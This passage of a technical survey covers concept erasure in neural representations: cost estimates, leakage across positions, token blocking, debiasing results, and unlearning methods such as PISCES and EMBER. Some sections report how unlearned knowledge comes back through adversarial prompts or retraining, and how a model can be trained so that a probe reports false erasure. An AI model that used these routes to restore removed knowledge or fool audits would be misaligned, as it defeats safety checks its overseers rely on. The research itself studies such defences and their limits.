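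For 1,024 positions with 4,096 entries each, the concatenated vector has about 4.2 million entries. The table shows the storage needed for a full array of each kind of moment at four bytes per number. Storing duplicate entries only once would reduce this by a factor of two to six.

| Moments | Numbers | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix of one vector | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 67 megabytes |
| Covariance matrix of the whole sequence | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 70 terabytes |
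| All third-order products in the sequence | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 295 exabytes |

Collecting enough text may be harder than storing the data. With 100,000 sample texts, an engineer could store the activations themselves, about 1.7 terabytes, instead of building the covariance matrix. But an estimate from those texts covers fewer than 100,000 of the 4.2 million dimensions. QLEACE needs an invertible covariance matrix for each class, which takes more than 4.2 million texts, or over four billion tokens, per class.

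The edit also could not be used while a model generates text, because the new vector at each position would generally depend on the vectors at all other positions, including those the model has not reached yet.

#### Third-order products

Even a perfect match of the sequence's means and covariances would leave information that attention can use. *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (2026) analyses attention without the softmax, in which every output entry is a cubic polynomial in the input entries. Up to scaling, the output at position $i$ is

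$$o_i=W_V\Big(\sum_j h_jh_j^\top\Big)W_K^\top W_Q\,h_i.$$

The sum in brackets measures how the entries vary together across the context, and the head multiplies it by the vector at the query's position. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) predicts that in long contexts, the output of ordinary softmax attention points in the direction given by the same formula, with the tokens' covariance matrix in place of the sum. This prediction applies to a class of inputs that includes normally distributed ones.

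A label $z = \pm 1$ can be encoded so that only these products carry it. Suppose the query's position holds a random sign $s$, and every other position holds an independent random sign, multiplied by 2 if $sz=1$ and by 1 if $sz=-1$. The numbers at the other positions are then more widely spread when $s$ matches the label than when it doesn't. All means and covariances, within and between positions, are the same for both labels, so the 70-terabyte condition holds and a quadratic eraser would change nothing.

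If a softmax head uses $s$ as its query and the other positions' numbers as both keys and values, its average output in a long context is about +0.58 for $z=1$ and −0.58 for $z=-1$. The class means differ, so a linear probe after attention can detect the label.

Even matching only the third-order products that appear in the formula for $o_i$ would take about 275 gigabytes for each query position. For a frozen model with known weights, an engineer can instead run each head and compare the class means of its outputs. This shows whether those heads produce a linear trace of the label, but it doesn't test other heads that an attacker might train.

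### Blocking tokens

A different kind of guarantee comes from preventing chosen tokens from affecting the output at all. Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, do this in a state space model, which processes tokens in order and carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Their model estimates whether a lung nodule on a CT scan is malignant. It divides the image into 64 patches, and a learned gate blocks 66% to 69% of them on new images.

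A closed patch could still affect the result along five paths inside the block. Parveen and Zia prove that, for a fixed set of closed patches, blocking two paths is enough. The model must set the patch to zero before the convolution that mixes neighbouring patches, and give it zero weight when it pools the patches at the end. Changing the content of a closed patch then does not change the output at all.

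Gating the step size, which controls how strongly a token updates the running state, turned out to be neither necessary nor sufficient, although researchers usually describe it as the selection mechanism of these models. When several blocks follow one another, the engineer also has to gate the residual connection and a branch that multiplies the output. Otherwise, a later block can regain access to the patch's content and use it.

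In checks of the proof on 15 trained models, the largest change in the outputs was exactly 0 whenever the conditions held, and between 4.1 and 6.7 when they did not. Blocking barely lowered the AUROC, which was 0.8425, compared with 0.8428 for a model without gates.

This guarantee covers nonlinear readers and needs no estimate of a population's statistics, but it assumes that the set of closed patches stays fixed, although the gate depends on the image. In an earlier version of the model, replacing the closed patches with air and recomputing the gate reopened all of them and changed the outputs.

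Parveen and Zia note that any network can achieve exact erasure by masking input tokens completely and excluding them from the final readout. Attention mixes information between tokens, as *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) points out for text encoders, so in a transformer the mask has to act before the first attention layer.

#### A concept is not a set of tokens

Blocking makes the output independent of particular tokens, but a concept can also be present in the tokens that remain. An engineer might block "she" and "her" in a biography that also mentions a women's college and a husband. The output is then a function of the remaining words and of which words the engineer blocked, so

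$$I(\text{output};Z)\le I(\text{open tokens},\,\text{blocking pattern};\,Z).$$

The right-hand side can be as large as the information in the full text. If the person's college reveals their gender, blocking the pronouns gives no guarantee about gender. The pattern of blocked words can also reveal gender, for example when the filter blocks more words in biographies of women than in biographies of men.

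Some of Ramnauth and Scassellati's prompts described a white bear without naming it, so there was no token naming the concept to block. Structural blocking therefore suits information whose location is known, such as a particular document or image patch. Blocking every token that might carry a diffuse concept could remove most of the text.

### Testing for leakage across positions

Since none of these certificates covers everything a transformer computes, an engineer also has to test for leakage by training a new probe on the edited model's activations after the next attention step. A concept may be unreadable right after the edit and return one step later, as Zhang and colleagues found in AION-1. The probe has to be new because one trained on the unedited model mostly relies on directions that the eraser has deleted, so it would probably fail even if the concept were still readable.

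The probe must also combine positions. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, argue that pooling over the sequence recovers information that no single position retains. Besides averaging, they use attention pooling, which learns a vector $q$ and gives a linear classifier the weighted sum

$$\sum_j a_jh_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot h_j)}{\sum_m\exp(q\cdot h_m)}.$$

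No pooling method is best for every concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared several on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For detecting high-stakes conversations, where evidence is spread over the text, averaging gave an AUROC of 0.774, attention pooling 0.755, and the best last-token probe 0.687. For sycophancy, where the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final words, a last-token probe did best, at 0.879, and the averaging probes did worst.

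Attention pooling can still miss a joint encoding because it scores each position from that position's vector alone, whereas an attention head can compare positions. In the three-position joint encoding, pooling with $q=(2,0)$ produces a weak trace of the label, but no linear classifier on the result is right more than 75% of the time, even though the model's attention head made the label perfectly readable. A stronger test would therefore train a small attention layer whose queries depend on the erased vectors.

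The test contexts should be as long as those the model handles in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that an attention probe trained on long contexts had an error of only about 2.4% on them. That training cost 22 times as much as training on short contexts.

Neeraj and Sarkar counted an erasure as complete only if a newly trained linear probe scored at most 0.02 above chance on held-out jets. Four of their nine physics concepts failed this check at the jet vector, even though the erasers were computed from 200,000 jets. For their random erasures, they drew from the directions in which activations vary between jets, which is a more demanding control than choosing directions uniformly at random.

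A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is gone. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to detect unsafe responses from six language models. They described each token by its angular distances to 600 reference examples. On these features, attention pooling did consistently worse than averaging, though the two did about equally well on ordinary activations. Giving the rare unsafe responses more weight in training helped substantially but did not close the gap overall.

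The information cannot have been missing, because attention pooling reduces to averaging when $q$ is zero and every position gets the same weight. The probe could have matched the average, but training did not find that solution, and Bakker and Louizos could not establish why.

An experimenter can check for such failures by planting a known label in the erased activations as a joint encoding and training the same probe to find it. If the probe misses the planted label, its failure to find the erased concept is very weak evidence that the concept is gone.

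## What erasure supports in debiasing

Leakage across positions matters less when the model's user keeps only one vector per input. In many debiasing applications, an engineer computes one vector for a text or image, erases an attribute from it, and passes the result to a linear classifier or a similarity search. The guarantee applies to single vectors, and a single vector is all the classifier or search receives for each input.

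### The biographies experiment

Belrose and colleagues tested erasure for debiasing in *LEACE* (2023). They ran short biographies, labelled with gender and profession, through a frozen BERT model and kept only the summary token's final vector. They erased gender from that vector, then predicted the profession from it with logistic regression.

To measure bias, they used the true-positive rate: of the people who really are surgeons, for example, the share whom the classifier labels as surgeons. For each profession $y$ in the set $C$, they took the difference between the rates for women and men, then combined the differences into one number:

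$$\text{Gap}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y\in C}\left(\text{TPR}_{\text{women},y}-\text{TPR}_{\text{men},y}\right)^2}$$

| Vectors | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, profession classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Before erasure, the classifier recognised women better than men in professions with many women, and men better than women in professions with few. Erasure lowered the correlation between the recognition gap between women and men in a profession and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392.

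Refitting the classifier undid about two thirds of the improvement in the gap. This matters because an organisation that receives erased vectors will often train its own classifier on them. The gender certificate covers every linear classifier, so it still holds after refitting, and the larger gap must come from something the certificate does not constrain.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) later found a smaller benefit on the same dataset, using a BERT model trained to predict professions. With the original output layer, LEACE reduced the gap from 14.2 to 12.1 percentage points. When the output layer was retrained, the gap was 13.1 points with LEACE and 14.2 without it. Accuracy hardly changed.

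### Why equal averages allow unequal error rates

Fairness researchers define equal treatment in several ways. Statistical parity requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, and equalised odds requires equal false-positive rates as well. Linear guardedness guarantees none of these for yes-or-no decisions, because it equalises only the groups' average scores. *LEACE* also uses the term "statistical parity" for this equality of average scores.

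When a profession is more common in one group, equal average scores can conflict with equal error rates. Suppose 60% of the men in a dataset are surgeons but only 20% of the women. A score averages 2 for surgeons and 0 for everyone else, regardless of gender. Its noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. With a cut-off of 1, the classifier recognises 84% of surgeons in both groups. But the average score is 1.2 for men and 0.4 for women, so the score violates guardedness.

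An eraser could equalise the averages by lowering every man's score by 0.4 and raising every woman's by 0.4. Both groups then average 0.8, but the error rates differ:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons correctly recognised | 73% | 92% |
| Others wrongly labelled as surgeons | 8% | 27% |

The original classifier had equal error rates, and the erasure created the gap.

He and colleagues derive the general rule. If surgeons score $d$ higher than others on average in both groups, guardedness forces women's scores to exceed those of men in the same occupation by

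$$(\pi_{\text{men}}-\pi_{\text{women}})\,d,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of surgeons in each group. The shift favours the group in which the profession is rarer. In the biographies, the unedited classifier was biased in the opposite direction, so a shift of this kind would narrow the gap. But the size of the shift depends on how common each profession is among men and women, not on how biased the classifier was, so there is no reason for the two to cancel exactly.

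### Removing source and language from document embeddings

LEACE's guarantee is better suited to similarity search over document embeddings, which represent each document by a single vector. When researchers pool documents from several sources, documents often seem similar because they share a source or a language, not a subject. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used LEACE to remove information about source and language from the embeddings.

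The standard measure of similarity is the dot product of two vectors. For two documents drawn independently from sources $c$ and $c'$, its average is

$$\mathbb E[x\cdot x'\mid c,c']=\mu_c\cdot\mu_{c'},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean vector of source $c$. LEACE makes all these means equal, so documents from the same source are on average no more similar than documents from different sources. The argument needs only equal means. It does not cover the similarity of a particular pair, and methods that use distances also depend on how widely each source's vectors spread.

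Fan and colleagues tested ten embedding models. In one task, the models had to use a summary of a court case to find the summary of the same case from another source or in another language. The table shows how often the right document ranked first in some of the tests.

| Search | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | E5-large | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| Swiss cases, German and French | E5-base | 17.8% | 74.8% |
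| Swiss cases, German and Italian | MiniLM | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | E5-base | 18.8% | 34.1% |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Oyez | GIST-large | 78.7% | 83.4% |

The multilingual E5 models apparently already represented the content of the cases similarly across languages, but a large difference between languages hid this similarity. Removing the language signal helped MiniLM little, probably because the model represents German and Italian poorly.

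Erasure also improved clustering by topic. In a mixture of congressional bills and newspaper articles, cluster purity with GIST-small rose from 0.380 to 0.549. Purity measures how much of each cluster belongs to a single topic. Some other combinations of model and texts barely changed, such as E5-small on executive orders and newspaper articles, where purity went from 0.289 to 0.290.

To check whether erasure hurt performance on other tasks, Fan and colleagues applied erasers fitted on two of their collections to unrelated retrieval and similarity benchmarks. Average performance did not fall. The gains were largest where the embeddings' strongest direction of variation explained the most variance. In the example they plotted, that direction separated the languages almost perfectly.

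The method requires a source or language label for every document used in fitting. It did not help with English news articles from dozens of sources, many of which contributed only a handful of articles. Fan and colleagues also mention that LEACE gave mixed results in earlier work on multilingual retrieval. Where the method does work, better search results are enough to show it, and nobody needs to prove that a document's language has become unrecoverable.

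### Conditional leakage

Privacy and fairness claims often depend on what a reader can still recover. He and colleagues separate two ways of learning a sensitive attribute $Z$ from a vector released for a permitted task $W$. Imputation is possible when the task and the attribute are related, because anyone who knows the answer to the task can then guess the attribute better than chance. Conditional leakage is whatever the vector reveals about $Z$ among people with the same value of $W$. In the hospital example, a collapsed lung makes a chest tube likely, so a reader who knows a patient has a collapsed lung can guess that the patient had a tube, which is imputation. Conditional leakage would let the reader tell which of the patients with a collapsed lung had one.

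#### The CelebA study

To measure conditional leakage across many pairs of attributes, He and colleagues used photographs from CelebA. In each pair, one attribute, such as smiling, was the permitted task and the other, such as high cheekbones, was the sensitive attribute. They used 20% of the people in the dataset for exploration and did not look at the other 80% until the main experiment. Of the 100 pairs they chose in advance, 85 had enough images in every combination of the two attributes.

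Four frozen image encoders turned each photograph into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers fitted LEACE on one set of people, trained attackers on another, and tested them on a third. They gave the attackers the true task label along with the erased vector, then measured how well the attackers ranked people by the sensitive attribute within each task group. They trained linear and nonlinear attackers and reported whichever did better on validation data.

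| Encoder | AUROC within task groups after LEACE | Share of original conditional leakage left |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.900 | 96.3% |
| DINOv2 | 0.895 | 97.3% |
| SigLIP | 0.899 | 95.5% |
| MAE | 0.860 | 91.5% |

An engineer who relied on a linear probe's score of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data would have approved vectors that still held over 90% of the conditional leakage.

Most of this leakage occurs because the attackers are nonlinear, not because they know the task label. Removing the label changed their AUROC by only about 0.003 on average. A linear attacker with the label scored 0.579 on CLIP vectors, and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of pairs. Many of the CelebA pairs are only weakly related, so they are not a demanding test of how much the task label adds.

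The chest X-rays are a more demanding case because diagnosis and chest tubes are strongly associated. The diagnosis alone predicts a chest tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the vector still contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. An attacker given both the vector and the diagnosis scored 0.771 within the diagnosis groups, where the diagnosis alone would give 0.5. Comparing the diagnosis-only score with the 0.804 scored by an attacker given only the vector would miss this.

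#### Why perfect erasure does not help

A stronger eraser cannot solve this problem. He and colleagues prove that if the task and the attribute are related, no useful release can be free of both overall and conditional leakage. Let $E$ be the erased vector, and suppose that it reveals nothing about $Z$ once $W$ is known. Its distribution in each group of $Z$ is then a mixture of its distributions for the two values of $W$, so

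$$P(E\mid Z=1)-P(E\mid Z=0)=(\pi_1-\pi_0)\,\big[P(E\mid W=1)-P(E\mid W=0)\big],$$

where $\pi_z$ is the share of people with $W=1$ in group $z$. Perfect global erasure makes the left side zero. Since the task and the attribute are related, $\pi_1-\pi_0$ is not zero, so the bracket must be. The vector then has the same distribution for both values of $W$ and is useless for the task.

The same conflict arises in nonlinear erasure. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress a vector into a code independent of the concept, and a second to rebuild the vector from that code and the concept label. They prove that if independence and reconstruction are both perfect, the method removes the concept and keeps everything else. The proof assumes that the information worth keeping is independent of the concept, and they acknowledge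 that otherwise perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible. Training may also fall short of perfect independence and perfect reconstruction.

The data custodian therefore has to choose which leakage to prevent. He and colleagues recommend erasing the attribute within each task group when the attribute and task are strongly related. In the X-ray data, LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while their within-group version lowered it only to 0.865. Within the diagnosis groups, the best attackers did about equally well against both versions (0.771 and 0.767), so ordinary LEACE did more damage without giving more protection there. Over all the CelebA pairs, the within-group version's advantage in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it appeared mainly in the strongly related pairs.

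The researchers also tested a method, proposed for medical images, that performs the same operation as Oracle LEACE. It raised the nonlinear attacker's AUROC within the diagnosis groups by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited vectors. Here the method backfired on vectors from frozen encoders because the attacker could train on the edited vectors.

### SPLINCE

A custodian who wants to erase the attribute globally can still try to protect the task. Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version) for this purpose. It adds a condition to LEACE. With $Y$ as the task label, the matrix $A$ must satisfy

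$$A\Sigma_{xZ}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad A\Sigma_{xY}=\Sigma_{xY}.$$

SPLINCE edits vectors with a matrix that removes their covariance with the concept and exactly preserves their covariance with the task. Of all the matrices that do both, it uses the one that changes the vectors least. No such matrix exists if the concept and the task co-vary with the vectors along the same direction.

Suppose the concept $z$ and the task label $y$ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and agree 90% of the time. The vector has entries $x_1=z+e_1$ and $x_2=y+e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise with variance 1. Both erasers keep the same single number, $t=x_2-0.8\,x_1$, but place it along different directions:

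$$\text{LEACE: }(-0.40,\;0.68)\,t\qquad\text{SPLINCE: }(2.22,\;2.78)\,t.$$

The unedited vector's covariance with the task is $(0.8,\,1)$. LEACE reduces it to $(-0.14,\,0.24)$, whose squared length is about 5% of the original, while SPLINCE leaves it unchanged. But SPLINCE has to magnify $t$ to do this, and its mean squared change is 25.3, compared with 2.8 for LEACE.

Because both outputs contain only $t$, a newly trained linear classifier can make the same predictions from either. Holstege and colleagues prove this for any two projections that delete the same directions, provided training has a unique best solution and uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). SPLINCE can therefore help only if training uses regularisation or the later layers stay frozen.

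With regularisation, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE when the researchers made gender and profession strongly related in the training data. On the full set of 28 professions, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable after retraining. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* also found little difference between them in worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of task and concept where the classifier is least accurate. On bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 13.71% for both methods, compared with 56.54% for unedited vectors. Training a transformation to separate the task from the concept before applying LEACE raised it to 74.45%.

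The frozen case applies to language models. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of three Llama models and gave them prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". They measured how a profession's stereotype and factual gender, as in "waitress", affected the odds that the next word would be "he" rather than "she". Each number in the table is the factor by which a one-unit higher male score multiplies the odds of "he", so 1 means no effect.

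| Model | Stereotype: unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE | Factual: unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly removed the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect. But in two of the models, SPLINCE made the factual effect much stronger than it was before the edit, so preserving a covariance did not preserve the model's behaviour. When the researchers edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factual effect rose to 78.17. In a separate test of which profession a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE did worse as they applied it to more layers. The researchers acknowledge that the method can distort the vectors and sometimes fails in middle layers.

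SPLINCE also leaves conditional leakage in place. It erases the concept globally but preserves the linear task signal, so the result of He and colleagues implies that some linear trace of the concept must remain within the task groups whenever the concept and the task are related.

### Does the language model still use gender?

Suppose an engineer erases gender from every token vector in a language model and announces that the model no longer uses gender. The certificate does not support this claim, since later layers can recover gender from several positions or by nonlinear processing. Taken literally, the claim may not even be desirable, because a model needs gender to connect "she" with the right person in a story. A more useful version is that gender no longer affects a particular decision, such as whom to interview, beyond what the permitted information implies. That would require several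 kinds of evidence:

1. New probes, linear and nonlinear, fail to recover gender among applicants with the same relevant qualifications, on texts that the engineer did not use to fit the eraser.
2. Probes that can combine positions also fail after later attention layers.
3. Changing the gender in an application leaves the decision on that application unchanged. The test has to include indirect cues as well as names and pronouns, in prompts like those the employer really uses.
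4. The model still judges qualifications well, and deleting comparable random directions does not produce the same change in its decisions.

The strongest evidence of the third kind is in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). They gave language models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. With simple prompts and an instruction to avoid bias, the gaps in interview rates were small. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

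The researchers then edited four open models at every token position and every layer. For each attribute they computed a direction $u$ from the difference between the group means, with each entry divided by its standard deviation, and moved every vector to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

$$v'=v-\sum_{\text{race, gender}}\left(u\cdot v-b\right)u.$$

Here $b$ is the midpoint. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and typically below 1. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni group, even though the researchers had computed the directions from a separate synthetic dataset with explicit signals. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

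This edit does not generally achieve linear guardedness. Dividing by the standard deviations makes $u$ point in a different direction from the difference in means, so removing $u$ leaves part of that difference behind. The method therefore reduced the gaps without guaranteeing linear guardedness for even one vector. Neither such a guarantee nor a change in behaviour implies the other.

The experiment did not test whether race or gender remained readable inside the edited models. Either attribute could also still affect individual decisions when the average gap is small, because changes in favour of some women, for example, could cancel changes against others. Karvonen and Marks claim only to reduce bias in particular decisions, not to remove demographic concepts from the model. They tested two racial groups and two genders, and mostly did not include detailed job descriptions.

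The reduction can still be worth having for an employer. One model showed an 11-point gap before the edit, which means that race changed the decision on at least 110 of every 1,000 résumés. With a gap of 2.5 points, that minimum is 25. Linear erasure is weak against an attacker who trains a new classifier on the activations, but the employer faces no such attacker, so this weakness matters less than it does for a hospital that releases vectors. The employer can defend a measured claim about the decisions it tested. It would need to repeat the measurement after changing the prompt, the model or the applicant pool, since Karvonen and Marks found that a few added details were enough to bring bias back in unedited models.

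## What erasure supports in unlearning

An employer who wants fair interview decisions can measure those decisions and leave the model's internal knowledge alone. Unlearning usually promises more. A developer who announces that a language model has forgotten a novel, a person's address or the recipe for a toxin could mean any of four things:

- A probe cannot read the information from the model's activations.
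- The model does not output the information.
- The weights do not hold the information.
- Nobody can bring the information back by training the model further.

Unlearning cannot make it impossible to restore the information through further training, because anyone who owns the novel can train a model on it. A more useful claim is that restoring the information takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

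LEACE's certificate supports only the claim about probes, and only for linear probes on the unit used to fit the eraser. LEACE also works better for attributes such as gender than for knowledge, because it erases a label, such as whether a passage is about Harry Potter. The fact that Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione is stored as an association in the weights, and it affects the activations only when a prompt makes it relevant. An eraser can remove the topic label from the vectors at one layer without changing that association.

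### Memorised text

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested whether a model still recites a text after they delete the direction that a probe uses to detect it. One of their models, Pythia-70M, reproduces the opening of the MIT software licence almost word for word. A probe could separate this text from a paraphrase by its wording alone. They therefore collected several memorised texts, wrote a paraphrase of each that the model had not memorised, trained the probe on all the pairs but one, and tested it on the remaining pair. They then subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe, trained to separate two sets of paraphrases, from the accuracy of the first. The difference measures what memorised texts share with each other but not with paraphrases.

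Averaged over layers, the gap was between 0.19 and 0.35 in three models with up to 7 billion parameters. Part of it does not come from memory, because an untrained network with Pythia-70M's architecture had an average gap of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model on the same texts. The deeper layers are better evidence of memory, since the gap at the last layer was 0.241 in the trained model and −0.042 in the untrained one.

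At the fourth of Pythia-70M's six layers, where the gap was largest, Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction $\hat w$ from the activation vectors:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

The gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161. The remaining gap is unsurprising because deleting one probe's direction, like a single round of INLP, does not necessarily make the class means equal. The gap partly recovered by the last layer. Deleting most of what the probe could detect had very little effect on the output. The model still recited the memorised texts, and their log-probability fell by at most 0.116 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token, which lowers the typical probability of each correct token by about 11%.

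Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make a text less likely, lowered the log-probability of the memorised texts by 62 nats per token but also ruined the model. A probe at the last layer scored 0.929 both before and after. This is weak evidence that the information survived, because the test used only seven memorised texts, and with shuffled labels the best score over five layers reached 0.929 about one time in twenty.

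Rupa and Andy got a clearer result with a small transformer they had trained to recite nine secrets. They retrained it to imitate a second model that had never memorised the secrets. The probability of the secrets fell from 0.98 to about 0.00003, but a probe still scored 0.922 on the retrained model, compared with at most 0.661 on the second model. In a version with a single secret, the only intervention they found that removed both the recitation and the probe's signal was setting the embeddings of the secret's tokens to zero.

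#### Probes that fail for the wrong reason

Rupa and Andy also trained Pythia-70M to make memorised texts and paraphrases look alike along the probe's direction at the final token. A new probe at the last layer then had 0% accuracy on held-out texts, so reversing its answers would have classified every text correctly. For a two-class probe, accuracy far below chance is a sign that the information is still there, though an auditor might report it as complete erasure.

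The training had also covered only one position. A linear probe on the average over all positions scored between 0.914 and 0.955 in the middle layers. Training on the average instead lowered the linear probe's score in those layers to between 0.548 and 0.568, but the best nonlinear probe still reached 0.789. At the last layer, the score was back up to 0.929.

A successful probe is also limited as evidence, because it receives the activations for a passage that the auditor already has. It can show that the model treats the passage as familiar, but not that someone without the passage could extract it. Rupa and Andy leave measuring extraction to later work, which they say would turn a finding about encoding into an estimate of risk. Their texts were mostly software licences and web boilerplate, so the results may differ for private or dangerous information.

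### Knowledge that a model holds but does not state

Looking directly at the weights is another way to check whether information has gone. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, start from the fact that a feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum,

$$\sum_i a_i(h)\,v_i,$$

where the vectors $v_i$ are part of the weights and the numbers $a_i(h)$ depend on the input. Multiplying one of these vectors by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For one vector in LLaMA 2 7B, the top tokens include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "wand".

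Hong and colleagues added random noise to each candidate vector and kept those for which this changed the model's answers about the concept but not its answers about other things, which left 285 vectors across two models. The existing unlearning methods they tested stopped the models from generating the information but hardly changed these vectors, and adversarial prompts that bypassed the unlearning reactivated them. The results show that a model can stop stating information that its weights still hold. However, the selection favours concepts that depend heavily on one vector, so most knowledge may not be so easy to locate.

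Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Erase or Hide?* that widely used unlearning methods leave the knowledge in place and create neurons that counteract it. Later training can therefore bring the knowledge back. They tested this with both ordinary instruction-following data and a deliberate attack.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that even after a fact is successfully deleted, a model can often work it out from related facts. Suppose a model no longer contains Anna's birthplace, but still contains the facts that she was born in the same town as her brother and that he was born in Lyon. It can then infer in two steps that Anna was born in Lyon. The paper's method searches for such chains of reasoning and removes enough of the supporting facts to break every chain it finds.

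### Editing the feed-forward weights

PISCES, a method from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edits the vectors $v_i$ themselves. A single vector often contributes to several concepts, so PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to break it into features:

$$v_i\approx\sum_f m_{i,f}\,w_f.$$

The researchers look for features whose top-scoring tokens belong to the target concept and check these features by hand. PISCES then sets their coefficients $m_{i,f}$ to negative values, rebuilds each vector and puts it back into the model. It edits only the vectors in which the features are strong, because each reconstruction introduces a small error.

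The researchers tested for hidden knowledge by training each edited model on text about the concept, from which they had removed every passage that answered a test question. If the model could then answer the questions again, most of the answers must have come from its weights. The table shows performance as a percentage of the unedited model's, averaged over 11 concepts. RMU trains a model to replace its internal representations of the concept with random ones, and MEMIT edits the weights that store individual facts. MMLU covers general knowledge.

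| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

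On Llama, PISCES and RMU appeared equally effective before retraining. The RMU model then recovered almost all of its original performance, so it still held the knowledge while answering more than nine in ten questions incorrectly. PISCES did better, but retraining still restored about half of the original performance in Gemma and about two thirds in Llama.

PISCES edits only the feed-forward layers, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that attention heads may store knowledge too. The method also depends on the autoencoder having a clean feature for the concept. It worked well for golf and baseball, but less well for uranium.

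### Editing the token embeddings

Before the first layer, a language model looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its embedding. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that knowledge left in these vectors makes an erased concept easier to relearn. Their method, EMBER, removes it in three steps:

1. Take the tokens in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and express their embeddings as sums of shared directions, each used by only a few tokens.
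2. Pick out the directions that belong mainly to the concept's tokens, and have a language model check them.
3. Subtract those directions from the embeddings of the concept's tokens.

For Harry Potter, the edit affects tokens such as "Hogwarts" and "Harry". In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed at most 174 tokens per concept, about 0.14% of the vocabulary. It covers every occurrence of an edited token because it acts before attention moves information between positions.

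EMBER works best when combined with a method that edits the layers. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, averaged over 18 concepts. Guessing would score 25%. CRISP trains the model to suppress autoencoder features linked to the concept, and SNMF deletes concept directions from the feed-forward weights.

| Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Erased concept after retraining |
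|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.4% | 92.4% | 65.0% | – |
| RMU | 22.8% | 78.0% | 62.2% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 81.6% | 62.0% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76.6% | 59.3% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 52% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29.1% | 76.4% | 60.4% | 35% |

Before retraining, adding EMBER to RMU did not change accuracy on the erased concept, because RMU alone had already reduced it to chance. After retraining, however, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy with EMBER added was 47% instead of 56% for RMU and 42% instead of 55% for CRISP. The direction of the edit matters as well as the choice of tokens. EMBER alone reduced Llama's accuracy on the concept to 45.8%, whereas random noise of a similar size on the same embeddings left it at 76.9%.

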